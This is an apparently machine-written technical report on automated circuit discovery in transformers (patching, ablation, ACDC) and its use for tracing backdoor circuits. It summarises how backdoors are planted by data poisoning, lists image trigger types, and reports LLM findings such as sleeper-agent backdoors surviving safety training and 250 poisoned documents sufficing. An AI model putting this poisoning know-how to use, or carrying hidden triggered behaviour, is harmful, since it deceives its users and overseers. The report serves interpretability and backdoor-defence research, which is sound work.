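# Automated circuit discovery in transformers and its use for tracing backdoor circuits

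## What are a circuit and a backdoor in a transformer?

Automated circuit discovery is a family of methods for finding a circuit, the small set of components inside a trained neural network that produces a particular behaviour. It belongs to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer trained networks into algorithms a person can follow. The networks discussed here are transformers, the architecture behind current language models and many image classifiers. A backdoor is a behaviour that someone has planted in a network and that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. For example, a classifier with a backdoor might recognise road signs correctly but report a speed limit whenever a small white square appears in the corner of the picture. Some part of the network must produce that behaviour, so a search for circuits should in principle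 be able to find it.

### The transformer as a graph

A transformer works on a sequence of tokens, which in a language model are words or pieces of words. The model turns each token into a vector, which has a few hundred numbers in small models and tens of thousands in large ones, and passes these vectors through a stack of blocks. Each block has an attention layer followed by an MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer, which is a plain network of neurons. Much circuit research follows the description of this computation in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). Each layer adds its output to the vector it receives rather than replacing that vector. The running sum at each token position is called the residual stream. At any depth, it equals the original token vector plus the outputs of all earlier layers.

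An attention layer consists of several heads that work in parallel. Textbooks usually stack the heads' results and multiply the stack by one large matrix, but Elhage and colleagues show that this is algebraically the same as letting each head add its own output to the residual stream. What a head does is move information from one token position to another. At position i its output is

outputᵢ = W_O · Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ · W_V · xⱼ

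where xⱼ is the residual stream at position j. The attention weights Aᵢⱼ fix how much position i takes from position j, and the head computes them by comparing a "query" vector from i with a "key" vector from j. The matrices W_V and W_O fix what the head copies and in which directions of the stream the copy lands. An MLP layer carries nothing across positions; it acts on each token separately.

Because the residual stream is a sum, the output of a head in layer 2 reaches a head in layer 9 directly, as one term among many, whether or not the layers in between use it. Layer normalisation, a rescaling step before each layer, makes the weight of each term depend a little on all the others. In the resulting graph, every attention head and every MLP layer is a node, and an edge is the contribution that one node's output makes to a later node's input through the residual stream. GPT-2 Small, a 2019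 OpenAI language model and the field's usual test model, has 12 layers, each with 12 heads and one MLP layer, so it has 156 nodes. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) report about 32,000 edges in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*. Joining every node to every later one gives roughly that number if a head's query, key and value inputs count as three separate endpoints. Researchers can also draw the graph more finely, with a node for each neuron or each token position.

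A vision transformer differs mainly in what its tokens are. It cuts the image into fixed-size square patches and treats each one as a token, then adds an extra token, written [CLS], that corresponds to no part of the image. A patch can draw on any other patch, whereas a token in a GPT-style model can draw only on tokens before it. Attention heads carry information from the patches into [CLS] across the blocks. After the last block, a class head (a final layer, not an attention head) turns the [CLS] state into one score per class. Some variants, such as Swin, have no [CLS] token. *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* (Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues, 2026) uses ViT-B/16 for most of its experiments. This model has 12 blocks and divides a 224 by 224 pixel image into 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels.

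### Finding a circuit: patching and ablation

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) defines a circuit as a subgraph C of the model's graph M that is responsible for some behaviour. To test this, the experimenter knocks out every node of M that is not in C and runs the model on an input x. If the output, written C(x), still shows the behaviour, C is a candidate circuit for it. In older work on convolutional vision networks, circuits are made of features, which are directions in the network's activations that represent something recognisable. In this report, the parts of a circuit are always components.

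The basic tool is activation patching, which requires two inputs. The behaviour input elicits the behaviour under study. The contrast input resembles it as closely as possible but lacks whatever elicits the behaviour. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, use the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in", which a language model completes with "Paris", and set against it "The Colosseum is in", which yields "Rome". A patch then takes three runs of the model:

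1. Run the model on the Eiffel Tower prompt and store the activations of its nodes.
2. Run it on the Colosseum prompt and record the output.
3. Run it on the Colosseum prompt again, but overwrite one node's activation with the stored value from the first run.

If the third run moves towards "Paris", that node carries information which distinguishes the two prompts. Zhang and Nanda recommend measuring the move by the logit difference LD, the model's raw score for "Paris" minus its raw score for "Rome", and scaling it:

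patching effect = (LD patched − LD contrast) / (LD behaviour − LD contrast)

A value of 0 means the patch changed nothing, and 1 means it fully restored the behaviour. For example, suppose LD is 4 on the Eiffel Tower prompt and −4 on the Colosseum prompt. If patching one MLP layer brings LD to 0, the effect of that layer is 0.5. The experimenter repeats this for every node to see which ones contribute to the behaviour.

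One can also patch activations from the contrast run into the behaviour run and see what breaks. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) stress in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that the two directions are not equivalent. Restoring the behaviour shows which activations are sufficient for it, while breaking it shows which are necessary. If a node C needs signals from both A and B, restoring A alone has no effect, because B still has its contrast value, but damaging A alone breaks the behaviour. If C needs only one of the two signals, damaging A alone has no effect, but restoring A alone brings the behaviour back. A search in only one direction can therefore miss parts of a circuit.

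The result also depends heavily on the contrast input, since a patch can only locate what differs between the two runs. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of "The Colosseum is in". Contrasting it with a prompt about the Louvre finds the nodes that deal with the landmark, while contrasting it with the same phrase in Italian finds the nodes that deal with language. Zhang and Nanda compared two ways of corrupting a prompt in GPT-2 XL, a larger version of GPT-2 Small. Adding random noise to the subject's token vectors produced peaks in the MLP layers two to five times as high as swapping in another landmark did. They suspect that noise puts the model into states that don't occur on real text, and they recommend swapping instead.

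Patching a node alters what every later node receives. To test a single edge, the experimenter changes the node's contribution to only one later node, while the others still receive the original contribution. Wang and colleagues introduced this method as path patching. It can show whether node A acts on the output directly or through node B, which patching whole nodes can't distinguish.

Ablation removes a component's information instead of testing a particular replacement, and the literature uses three versions of it:

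- Zero ablation sets the component's output to zero. Wang and colleagues object that zero is an arbitrary value, since later nodes may rely on the component's average output as a constant offset, and they found the results noisy.
- Mean ablation substitutes the component's average over some reference set, which deletes what varies across the set and keeps what is constant. The set needs care. Wang and colleagues studied sentences in which one of two names occurs twice, and took their averages over sentences with three different names, because the original sentences would have left the fact of the repetition in the average.
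- Resample ablation substitutes the component's value on a contrast input, so it is the breaking kind of patch under another name. Conmy and colleagues prefer it because more interpretability projects have used it. They also cite an argument for it that Chan and colleagues made in 2022, namely that zeros and averages take a model too far from activations it could actually produce.

With these in hand one can define faithfulness, the degree to which the circuit alone reproduces the full model's behaviour. Conmy and colleagues run the full model G on a behaviour input x, then run the circuit H on the same x while every edge outside H carries its value from the contrast input x′. They average

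D_KL( G(x) ‖ H(x, x′) )

over many pairs of inputs. D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions coincide and grows as they come apart, so a low value means a faithful circuit. Faithfulness alone is cheap, since the whole model is perfectly faithful to itself. It becomes informative only together with the size of the circuit, and search algorithms such as ACDC, which Conmy and colleagues built, look for a graph that is both sparse and faithful.

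### Backdoors and their triggers

An attacker usually plants a backdoor by adding a small share of altered examples to the training data (poisoning), and in some attacks also controls the training process. The usual attack on an image classifier aims to make the model assign any image with the trigger to one chosen label, the target class, while classifying images without it as before. *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen et al., 2024), a benchmark of 20 attacks and 32 defences, measures the damage by the attack success rate (ASR), the share of triggered images that the model assigns to the target class. It also records the share assigned to their true class, which the following sections call recovered accuracy when it describes a model after an intervention. The two shares need not add up to one, because a defence can disable the backdoor and still leave the model assigning the image to a third, wrong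 class.

Patching papers and backdoor papers use the word "clean" in opposite senses. In patching papers, the clean input is the one that shows the behaviour, and the other is "corrupted". In backdoor papers, a clean image is one without a trigger, and clean accuracy is accuracy on such images. This becomes confusing when someone patches a backdoor. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues, 2026), for example, studies language models with a planted trigger and uses "clean" for the input that contains it. The terms "behaviour input" and "contrast input" avoid this ambiguity. For a backdoor, the behaviour input has the trigger and the contrast input does not.

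Six image attacks recur in the work on vision transformers. The last two columns of this table follow the classification by Wu and colleagues.

| Attack | What the trigger looks like | Visibility | Same in every image? |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | a small fixed pattern in one part of the picture | visible | yes |
| TrojanNN | a fixed patch whose pixel values strongly activate certain neurons | visible | yes |
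| Blended | a second picture laid faintly over the whole image | invisible | yes |
| WaNet | a slight, smooth warping of the whole image | invisible | no |
| SSBA | a faint pattern across the whole image, different for each one | invisible | no |
| BPP | slightly coarser colours across the whole image | invisible | no |

A typical BadNets trigger is a small white square in the corner of the image (*Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training*, 2025). BadNets and TrojanNN have static triggers, which are fixed, visible patterns. WaNet, SSBA and BPP have distributed triggers, which are faint changes that cover the whole image and differ from one image to the next. Blended fits neither description well, because its pattern, often a picture of Hello Kitty, is fixed but covers the whole image. *Shared Adversarial Unlearning* (2023) notes that the change is perceptible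 at BackdoorBench's default strength, so "invisible" overstates how well it is hidden. Karayalçin and colleagues count Blended as static.

Distributed triggers are harder to plant. *SoK* (2023), an evaluation of trigger characteristics, reports that BadNets reached an attack success rate of 99% at the highest share of poisoned data, compared with 90% for SSBA and 59% for WaNet, which both use distributed triggers. With 0.5% of the data poisoned, SSBA reached at most 50% and WaNet 12%.

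### Why backdoors matter, and why they suit circuit discovery

Two findings underlie the concern about backdoors in language models. In *Sleeper Agents* (January 2024), Hubinger and colleagues reported that backdoors they had fine-tuned into a model of Anthropic's Claude family survived standard safety training, particularly in larger models. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch and found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor at every size, although the largest models saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. One hundred documents were not enough. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training tokens.

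Souly and colleagues used 250 documents to plant a crude backdoor that made the model produce gibberish after the trigger, and they leave open whether subtler behaviours need more documents. Their pretraining backdoors also failed to survive later training, whereas those that Hubinger and colleagues inserted by fine-tuning survived safety training. Souly and colleagues therefore did not show that a backdoor planted with so few documents can outlast safety training.

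Backdoors are practical for circuit research because the experimenter can switch them on and off. Ordinary behaviours rarely have an obvious contrast input. For example, it is hard to find an image that matches a picture of a dog in everything except whatever makes the model answer "dog". With a backdoor, the same image with and without the trigger provides that contrast, and both versions can be run through the same model. Lasnier and colleagues criticise an earlier study for comparing a poisoned model with an unpoisoned one, because that comparison mixes the trigger's mechanism with every other change that poisoning made. For text, they also replace the real trigger, a sequence of three Latin words, with fake triggers of the same token length, so that the presence of odd Latin alone cannot explain the difference.

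The intended effect is also known, because whoever planted the backdoor chose the target class. The search can therefore measure the target class's score against the true class's score. But nobody knows in advance which heads and MLP layers produce the effect, so there is no known circuit to check the result against. The search also requires knowledge of the trigger. Karayalçin and colleagues relied on this knowledge throughout, but call it an unrealistic assumption for a defence.

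## What did the circuits traced by hand in language models show?

Before circuit discovery was automated, researchers traced circuits by hand, patching one component after another. Two circuits found this way in GPT-2 Small, in 2022 and 2023, became the benchmark for the first automated methods. Both are dated now, since the model is old and each task is a single templated sentence, but they still show in detail what a circuit can look like and where a search for one can go wrong.

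### Indirect object identification

The sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" should end with "Mary". Wang and colleagues call this task indirect object identification (IOI), because Mary is the indirect object of "gave". GPT-2 Small does it well. Over 100,000 such sentences it scored the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56. A simple rule solves the task: find the names, discard the one that occurs twice and output the one that is left. The circuit does roughly this, in three steps:

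1. At the second "John", Duplicate Token Heads attend to the first "John" and write its position into the residual stream. Induction Heads write the same signal by a longer route. Previous Token Heads have already copied information about "John" onto the next word, "went", and the Induction Heads attend from the second "John" to that word.
2. At the final "to", S-Inhibition Heads (S stands for the subject, John) attend to the second "John" and pick up the signal. Their output changes the queries of the Name Mover Heads, which then attend less to "John".
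3. Also at "to", the Name Mover Heads attend mostly to "Mary" and copy that name to the output.

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output. They path-patched each head's direct contribution to the output, using the three-name sentences as contrast inputs. Three heads in the last few layers strongly raised the logit difference, and the team called them Name Movers. To check that these heads copy names in general, the team took the residual stream at a name and passed it through each head's value and output matrices, as if the head attended to nothing else. The name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

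Applying the same procedure to the Name Movers' queries led the researchers to four S-Inhibition Heads, and from there to the Duplicate Token and Induction Heads, which detect the repeated name. These detecting heads mainly pass along the name's position in the sentence. When the researchers altered the position information in their output, the logit difference fell by at least 88% of the drop caused by patching the S-Inhibition Heads themselves. Changing the name but keeping its position produced less than 8% of that drop.

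The full circuit has 26 heads in seven groups. Besides the five groups above, it includes two Negative Name Movers, which lower the score of the correct name, and eight Backup Name Movers. When the researchers mean-ablated all other heads, the circuit kept 87% of the model's logit difference. The MLP layers ran as normal, so this figure covers only the attention heads. GPT-2 Small could not do the task when the researchers knocked out all MLP layers after the first, but they did not explain what those layers do.

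The circuit also suggested a way to make the model choose the wrong name. If the circuit works by detecting a repeated name, repeating both names should cause errors. Adding "Mary had a good day" in the middle of the passage made the model prefer the wrong name 23% of the time, compared with 0.7% on the ordinary sentences. When the extra sentence repeated John instead, the rate was 0.4%. Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have thought of this attack without knowing the circuit.

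### Greater-Than

In *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023) studied prompts such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" (wording shortened by Conmy and colleagues). GPT-2 Small tends to continue with a two-digit number above 17. The contrast prompt replaces the last two digits of the start year with 01, giving "The war lasted from 1501 to 15". A component that normally raises the probability of years after 17 will then raise the probability of any year after 01, including 02 to 17, which are wrong for the original prompt. The metric is the total probability of the valid end years minus that of the invalid ones. The full model averaged 81.7%.

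The circuit consists of seven attention heads in the middle and later layers and the last four MLP layers (8 to 11). The heads attend from the end of the prompt to the "17" and bring its value to the final position, because an MLP layer can't read from other positions. MLPs 9 and 10 then raise the scores of all the years above 17, while MLP 11 mostly favours the first 50 or so. MLP 8 affects the output largely through the other three. The summed output of the ten most important neurons in MLP 10 approximates the comparison, though no single neuron there makes it.

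When Hanna and colleagues replaced the activations outside the circuit with those from the contrast prompt, the model still scored 72.7%, which is 89.5% of its normal score. When they replaced only the circuit's activations, the score fell to −36.6%, so the model put more probability on the wrong years than on the right ones. The MLP layers do the comparing in this model, and a search restricted to attention heads would have missed them. This is a reason to include MLP layers when looking for a backdoor.

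The circuit also works on related prompts. It recovered 88.9% of performance on a sentence about a range of prices, but only 67.8% on a bare sequence of years, where the model also used MLP 7 and two more heads. When a prompt gives the year a war "ended in" and the model has to complete the year it "started in", GPT-2 Small still uses the same circuit and wrongly predicts a start year later than the end year.

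### Backup heads

Removing the Greater-Than circuit broke the behaviour, but knocking out all three Name Movers in the IOI circuit at once reduced the logit difference by only 5%, which surprised Wang and colleagues. When they ran path patching again on the damaged model, they found that other heads were now writing the correct name to the output. They called the eight with the strongest effect Backup Name Movers. In the intact model, four of the eight closely resemble the Name Movers, and the rest have different attention patterns.

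A search that scores components separately can therefore rank them in the wrong order. *Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of the behaviour disappears when each group of heads is patched with values from a contrast prompt. The backups scored 0.74 and the Name Movers 0.14, because the backups compensate when the Name Movers are removed. With later heads held at their original values so that they could not compensate, the Name Movers scored 1.16 and the backups 0.60.

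Wang and colleagues suspected that backup heads were a by-product of dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of the network and so rewards redundancy. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found the same compensation in a 7-billion-parameter language model trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the whole explanation. In one example, they ablated attention layer 18 on a factual prompt, and layer 20 contributed more to the answer than before. Some late MLP layers, which normally lower the score of the most likely word, also lowered it less. The repair is usually partial. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found repair for many later heads of Pythia-1B on a million tokens of ordinary text, but ablating these heads still changed the output by a small but noticeable amount.

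A component can thus matter without being necessary. The Name Movers write the answer in the intact model, yet the model still produces the answer when they are removed. Removing an entire circuit need not remove the behaviour either. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with a model that contains two identical circuits, either of which is enough to produce the behaviour. Each circuit has perfect faithfulness, but deleting only one changes nothing. A defender who ablates the heads that carry a backdoor therefore still has to check whether the attack success rate falls.

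To detect missing parts, Wang and colleagues proposed a test of completeness. If F is the average logit difference, M the model and C the circuit, then

| F(C without K) − F(M without K) |

should be small for every set K of nodes in the circuit. In other words, the circuit and the full model should respond alike to the same damage. The IOI circuit passed when they removed random sets or whole groups of heads. But a search for the worst sets found gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the model's original logit difference. The 26 heads are therefore a good account of how the model normally does the task, but not a complete one.

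### The workflow behind the handwork

Conmy and colleagues noticed that these studies, and a few others like them, had followed the same three steps:

1. Choose a behaviour, a dataset of prompts that elicits it and a metric that measures it.
2. Choose the units of the graph, for example whole heads and MLP layers or individual neurons.
3. Patch repeatedly, starting from the output, and discard every component or connection that makes little difference.

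Researchers then repeated the steps with a slightly different dataset or finer units until they were satisfied with the explanation. Conmy and colleagues automated only the third step. A person still has to choose the behaviour and the contrast inputs, and work out what the remaining components do.

Researchers compared the output of ACDC, an automated circuit discovery method, with the hand-traced circuits. Their tests included IOI, Greater-Than, completing Python documentation, and two tiny transformers compiled from known programs. ACDC found all five types of component in the Greater-Than circuit. However, this comparison assumes that the hand-traced circuits are correct, which the failed completeness test gives some reason to doubt.

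### Larger models and ordinary prompts

Model size is less of an obstacle than it was. The automated toolkit in *CircuitKIT* (2026) takes between 86 and 366 seconds to search for the IOI or Greater-Than circuit in models from GPT-2 Small (124 million parameters) to Phi-2 (2.8 billion). Vaidyanathan and colleagues searched for circuits for five tasks in models up to Llama-3.1-8B, and *A Implies B* (2024) analyses propositional reasoning in models of up to 27 billion parameters.

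Moving beyond templates is harder, partly because the circuit depends on the prompt's wording. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) compares circuits for 1,000 prompts that pose the same task in different templates. It finds that different templates trigger different circuits and concludes that a comprehensive circuit for a task may be unattainable. Franco (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, found that circuits for individual IOI prompts cluster by prompt structure. The models reused components across languages, but the signals passing between those components often differed. The circuit that Wang and colleagues built from 15 English templates in 2022 may therefore be an average over several mechanisms.

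Wu and Barez (2026), in *Query Circuits*, accept this and look for the circuit behind the answer to one particular prompt. Their main model is Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, which has 386,713 edges, and their prompts include multiple-choice exam questions from the MMLU benchmark. They measure how well a circuit C reproduces the model M on a question q by

1 − min( | L(M, q) − L(C, q) | / | L(M, q) − L(M, q′) | , 1 )

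Here q′ is the contrast prompt, and L is the probability of the correct option minus the average probability of the other three. The score is 1 when the circuit matches the model exactly, and 0 when the circuit's error is at least as large as the change in the model's output between q and q′. The more common measure, the share of performance recovered, can be badly misleading on a single question. On one marketing question it was 2.15, because the model's output hardly differed between q and q′ and the circuit's output overshot the model's.

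Standard circuit discovery methods work poorly on a single prompt. Wu and Barez used attribution patching, which estimates the effect of every edge from gradients. They blame the poor results on noise in the gradients and on interactions between edges, which individual scores ignore. Averaging over a large dataset hides much of the noise, but this is not possible with one prompt. They therefore had another language model write nine paraphrases of the question, scored the edges separately on all ten versions, built ten circuits and kept the one that best reproduced the answer to the original question. On MMLU, circuits with 5,000 edges, or 1.3% of the total, then reached an average score of 0.6. Without the paraphrases, reaching that score required about 200,000 edges, more than half of the total.

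Researchers who pick the best of ten circuits by the same score they then report favour circuits that scored well by chance. Wu and Barez examined this for one indirect object identification (IOI) prompt, using circuits of 500 edges each. The circuits for the prompt, its paraphrases and the whole task shared 66 edges. Wu and Barez take these edges as preliminary support for a shared core, but the rest of each circuit varied.

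Nguyen, Dang and Inoue (2026), in *Revealing Algorithmic Deductive Circuits for Logical Reasoning*, studied chains of written reasoning rather than single answers. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-4B and Phi-4 logic puzzles made of lettered facts and numbered rules, with worked examples in a fixed symbolic format. The models predicted most tokens in their reasoning with near certainty. The uncertain tokens came mainly where a model had to choose which premise to use, whether to add another, or which rule to apply. For each kind of choice, they changed a fact or rule in the prompt to make a contrast input and patched heads one at a time. The heads that read the facts and rules were in earlier layers than the heads that made the choices. In the Llama model, restoring one head raised the probability of the correct rule by more than 30 percentage points.

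Nguyen and colleagues then zero-ablated the heads they had found for all three decisions, about 3% of each model's heads. The share of correct reasoning steps fell almost to zero, from about 65% for Qwen3-8B and 50% for the Llama model. Removing the same number of random heads did much less damage. But removing the identified heads also hurt MMLU performance substantially more than random removal did, so these heads aren't specific to deduction. The circuits leave out the MLP layers, and Nguyen and colleagues caution that their findings may not carry over to reasoning in free text.

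## How does ACDC find a circuit edge by edge?

Automatic Circuit DisCovery (ACDC) automates the repeated patching that researchers had done by hand for the indirect object identification (IOI) and Greater-Than tasks. It starts with the whole model and tries deleting each edge in turn, keeping only those whose deletion noticeably changes the output. Conmy and colleagues presented it at NeurIPS 2023. Faster methods have appeared since, but researchers still used ACDC as a baseline in 2026.

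### The algorithm line by line

The user supplies a graph G of the model, a set of behaviour inputs, a contrast input for each of them, and a threshold τ (tau) greater than zero. ACDC runs the contrast inputs through the model and stores the activations. It then works on a graph H, which starts as a copy of G and shrinks until only the circuit is left:

1. Sort the nodes from output to input, so that each node comes after all the nodes that read from it.
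2. Take the first node in this order, v, and pick one edge into it, coming from an earlier node w.
3. Replace w's contribution to v with its value on the contrast input, and change nothing else.
4. Run the model and compute how far this raises the KL divergence from the full model: D_KL(G ‖ H without the edge) − D_KL(G ‖ H).
5. If the rise is below τ, delete the edge permanently, so that it carries its contrast value from then on. Otherwise, put it back.
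6. Do the same for every other edge into v, then move on to the next node.

Because ACDC works backwards from the output, it can remove whole branches of the graph. Once it has deleted every edge out of a node, nothing that enters the node can reach the output. Deleting the edges into the node then changes nothing, so ACDC deletes them too.

If P is the full model's distribution over the next token and Q is the circuit's, the KL divergence in step 4 is

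D_KL(P ‖ Q) = Σₜ P(t) · ln( P(t) / Q(t) )

where the sum runs over every token t in the vocabulary. For example, suppose there are only two possible next tokens, and the full model gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. If deleting one edge shifts the circuit's probabilities from these values to 0.85 and 0.15, the divergence rises from 0 to 0.011. If deleting a different edge shifts them to 0.6 and 0.4, it rises to 0.226. With τ = 0.0575, a value that Conmy and colleagues used for IOI, ACDC deletes the edge with the small effect and keeps the other.

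Unlike the logit difference, the KL divergence doesn't require the user to specify a right and a wrong answer. It only needs the model to output a probability distribution, so it also applies to the class probabilities of an image classifier. Deleting an edge sometimes brings the circuit's output closer to the model's, which lowers the divergence. ACDC always deletes such an edge.

### What the threshold trades off

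A higher τ lets ACDC delete more edges, which gives a smaller but less faithful circuit. Conmy and colleagues show this on the docstring task, in which a four-layer model without MLP layers has to name the next argument in a Python function's documentation. The last column of this table is the average score of the correct name minus that of a wrong one.

| Graph | Edges | KL divergence from the full model | Logit difference |
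|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 1,377 | 0 | 0.48 |
| ACDC, τ = 0.005 | 258 | 0.33 | 0.58 |
| ACDC, τ = 0.095 | 34 | 1.2 | −1.7 |
| Circuit traced by hand | 37 | 1.1 | −1.6 |

At the higher threshold, ACDC found almost the same circuit as Heimersheim and Janiak, who had studied this model by hand. But unlike the full model, both circuits on average score a wrong name above the correct one. Heimersheim and Janiak had proposed the 37 edges in their circuit without testing them, because they lacked software for switching off individual edges. Matching a hand-traced circuit therefore doesn't guarantee that a circuit can do the task.

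The threshold τ limits how much each deletion can raise the divergence, but not the total rise. ACDC makes hundreds or thousands of deletions, and their small effects add up. At τ = 0.005, the final divergence was 0.33, or 66 times the threshold. A user therefore has to measure the finished circuit's faithfulness separately. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) instead compares τ with the total divergence after each deletion, so in that version τ does limit how far the circuit can diverge from the model.

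### Redundant heads and the order of testing

ACDC never retests an edge it has deleted, which causes problems when two heads do the same job. Suppose heads a and b both feed a node whose output is min(1, a + b), and both equal 1 on the behaviour input and 0 on the contrast input. Either head alone produces the full output of 1. If ACDC tests a first, the search goes as follows.

| Test | a | b | Output | Decision |
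|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 1 | 1 | 1 | |
| Replace a | 0 | 1 | 1 | delete a |
| Replace b as well | 0 | 0 | 0 | keep b |

If ACDC tests head a first, deleting it changes nothing, so ACDC removes it. Head b then becomes necessary and stays. If ACDC tests b first, it removes b and keeps a. Either way, the circuit reproduces the model's output perfectly but contains only one of the two heads, and the result doesn't reveal the other.

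When both heads are required, however, ACDC keeps both, whichever it tests first. If the output is min(a, b), for example, replacing either head lowers it from 1 to 0.

Conmy and colleagues built a one-layer transformer with a redundant pair of this kind. ACDC recovered only one of the two heads. They tried two older methods on the same model. Subnetwork probing, which learns a mask over components, also found only one head, along with several irrelevant nodes. Head importance scores, which rank components by gradients, found neither, because a + b is 2 on the behaviour input, well above the cap of 1, so a slight change to either head has no effect on the output.

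*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) calls a pair of redundant heads an OR gate and a pair of heads that are both required an AND gate. A search that starts from the contrast input and restores edges one at a time has the opposite weakness: it finds both heads of an OR gate but only one head of an AND gate. Chen and colleagues therefore test every edge both by removing it and by restoring it. An edge that matters only when removed belongs to an AND gate, and one that matters only when restored belongs to an OR gate. An edge that matters in both tests contributes to the output independently.

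In GPT-2 Small on the IOI task, the inputs to an OR gate came almost exclusively from heads with the same function, which fits the idea that the gate joins backup routes. The inputs to an AND gate typically came from heads with different functions. Deleting the circuits found by the combined search damaged the model's performance more than deleting ordinary circuits of the same size, so the combined search had found parts that the ordinary one missed. However, the combined circuits were no more faithful when run on their own. The second test is therefore worth running when the goal is to disable the behaviour, but it adds little when the goal is only to find a small circuit that reproduces it.

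Chen and colleagues also measured how much circuits vary when the search is repeated with different random seeds. On IOI, two ordinary ACDC circuits of 5,000 edges differed by an average of 127 more edges than two circuits from the combined search. For circuits of 100 edges, the gap was 3.4 edges. This extra variation is small, about 3% of the circuit's size, but the edges involved may still be important.

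The order of testing also affected Conmy and colleagues' own results. By default, ACDC tests later layers before earlier ones and, within a layer, higher-numbered heads before lower-numbered ones. On the induction task, in which a small model completes a sequence that appeared earlier in the text (continuing "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs" with "ley"), testing the lower-numbered heads first gave better circuits. Head numbers are arbitrary, so there is no principled reason to choose either order within a layer.

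In a model with a backdoor, two heads might each carry enough of the trigger's signal to produce the target class. ACDC would then report only one of them, depending on the order in which it tested them.

### How well ACDC recovered known circuits

On the Greater-Than task, ACDC kept 68 of GPT-2 Small's roughly 32,000 edges. These covered all five types of component, and earlier manual work had found all 68. They included a path from the first MLP layer through attention heads in the middle layers to the late MLP layers. Conmy and colleagues counted 262 edges in the hand-traced circuit, so ACDC left out about three quarters of it. Some of the omitted edges probably don't matter, because the researchers had turned a diagram of groups into a list of edges by connecting every member of one group to every member of the next.

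For one IOI run, Conmy and colleagues used 50 sentences from a single template. At τ = 0.0575, ACDC found nine attention heads, all among the 26 that Wang and colleagues had identified. Conmy and colleagues report that these nine are sufficient for the task. The circuit lacked the Negative Name Movers, which lower the score of the correct name. ACDC found those only at a much lower threshold of 0.00398, where it kept 443 edges. This larger circuit also contained several heads that the manual study had not reported. Comparing it with the manual circuit can't show whether ACDC was wrong to include these heads or the manual study missed them.

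ACDC also helped with a behaviour that had no established circuit. Mathwin and colleagues used it to study how GPT-2 Small completes "So Dave is a really great friend, isn't" with "he". They gave several tokens their own nodes, so the result showed where in the sentence each component acted. The node with the most incoming edges was MLP 7 at the word "is". This was surprising because "is" does not indicate gender. Information about the name passed through that position on its way to the end of the sentence.

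Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC more systematically by comparing it with subnetwork probing (SP) and head importance scores (HISP) on five known circuits. Three were the IOI, Greater-Than and docstring circuits. The other two came from the tiny transformers compiled by a program called tracr. One computes the proportion of tokens so far that are the letter x, and the other reverses a list.

The researchers treated the search as a yes-or-no decision on each edge. The true positive rate is the share of the known circuit's edges that a method finds. The false positive rate is the share of all other edges that it wrongly includes. Varying τ, or the equivalent setting in the other methods, traces an ROC curve, which plots one rate against the other. The area under this curve (AUC) is 1 if some setting recovers the circuit exactly, and about 0.5 for random guessing. These are the results with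 contrast inputs. The tracr models output lists of numbers, so the measure for them is the distance from the correct list.

| Task | Quantity used in the search | ACDC | SP | HISP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Docstring | KL divergence | 0.982 | 0.937 | 0.805 |
| Greater-Than | KL divergence | 0.853 | 0.806 | 0.693 |
| IOI | KL divergence | 0.869 | 0.823 | 0.789 |
| Docstring | logit difference | 0.972 | 0.942 | 0.821 |
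| Greater-Than | probability difference | 0.461 | 0.812 | 0.706 |
| IOI | logit difference | 0.589 | 0.707 | 0.836 |
| Proportion of x | distance | 0.679 | 0.525 | 0.679 |
| List reversal | distance | 0.200 | 0.193 | 0.577 |

With KL divergence, ACDC did best on all three language tasks. SP and HISP are at a disadvantage in this comparison because they select nodes rather than edges, but ACDC also led on these tasks when the researchers scored nodes. On the compiled models, ACDC tied with HISP on one task and did far worse on the other. Conmy and colleagues claim that ACDC did best on list reversal, but their figures contradict this. Averaged over all five tasks, with KL divergence used for the language tasks, ACDC scores 0.72, HISP 0.71 and SP 0.66, which is too close to establish ACDC as the best method.

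In their university seminar notes, *Automatic Circuit Discovery*, Atkinson and Prakash (2024) call ACDC's results relatively poor. Atkinson attributes ACDC's fame less to the algorithm than to two ideas behind it: that a program can search for circuits, and that known circuits can be used to test such programs.

A high AUC can also hide many mistakes, because nearly all edges lie outside the circuit. In GPT-2 Small, a false positive rate of 1% means more than 300 wrong edges, several times the 68 in the Greater-Than circuit. In *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026), for example, a network trained to predict circuits had an AUC similar to ACDC's, but ACDC found more of the correct edges when each method could return no more edges than the true circuit has.

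Conmy and colleagues also checked whether the methods would find circuits where none should exist. They took the two-layer model used for the induction task and shuffled the weights of its attention heads, which destroyed the behaviour. They searched the shuffled model for a circuit that reproduced the original model's output. With zero ablation, SP and HISP partly reproduced that output, and SP also did so to some extent with contrast inputs. ACDC was less prone to this error.

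### Sensitivity to the metric and the contrast input

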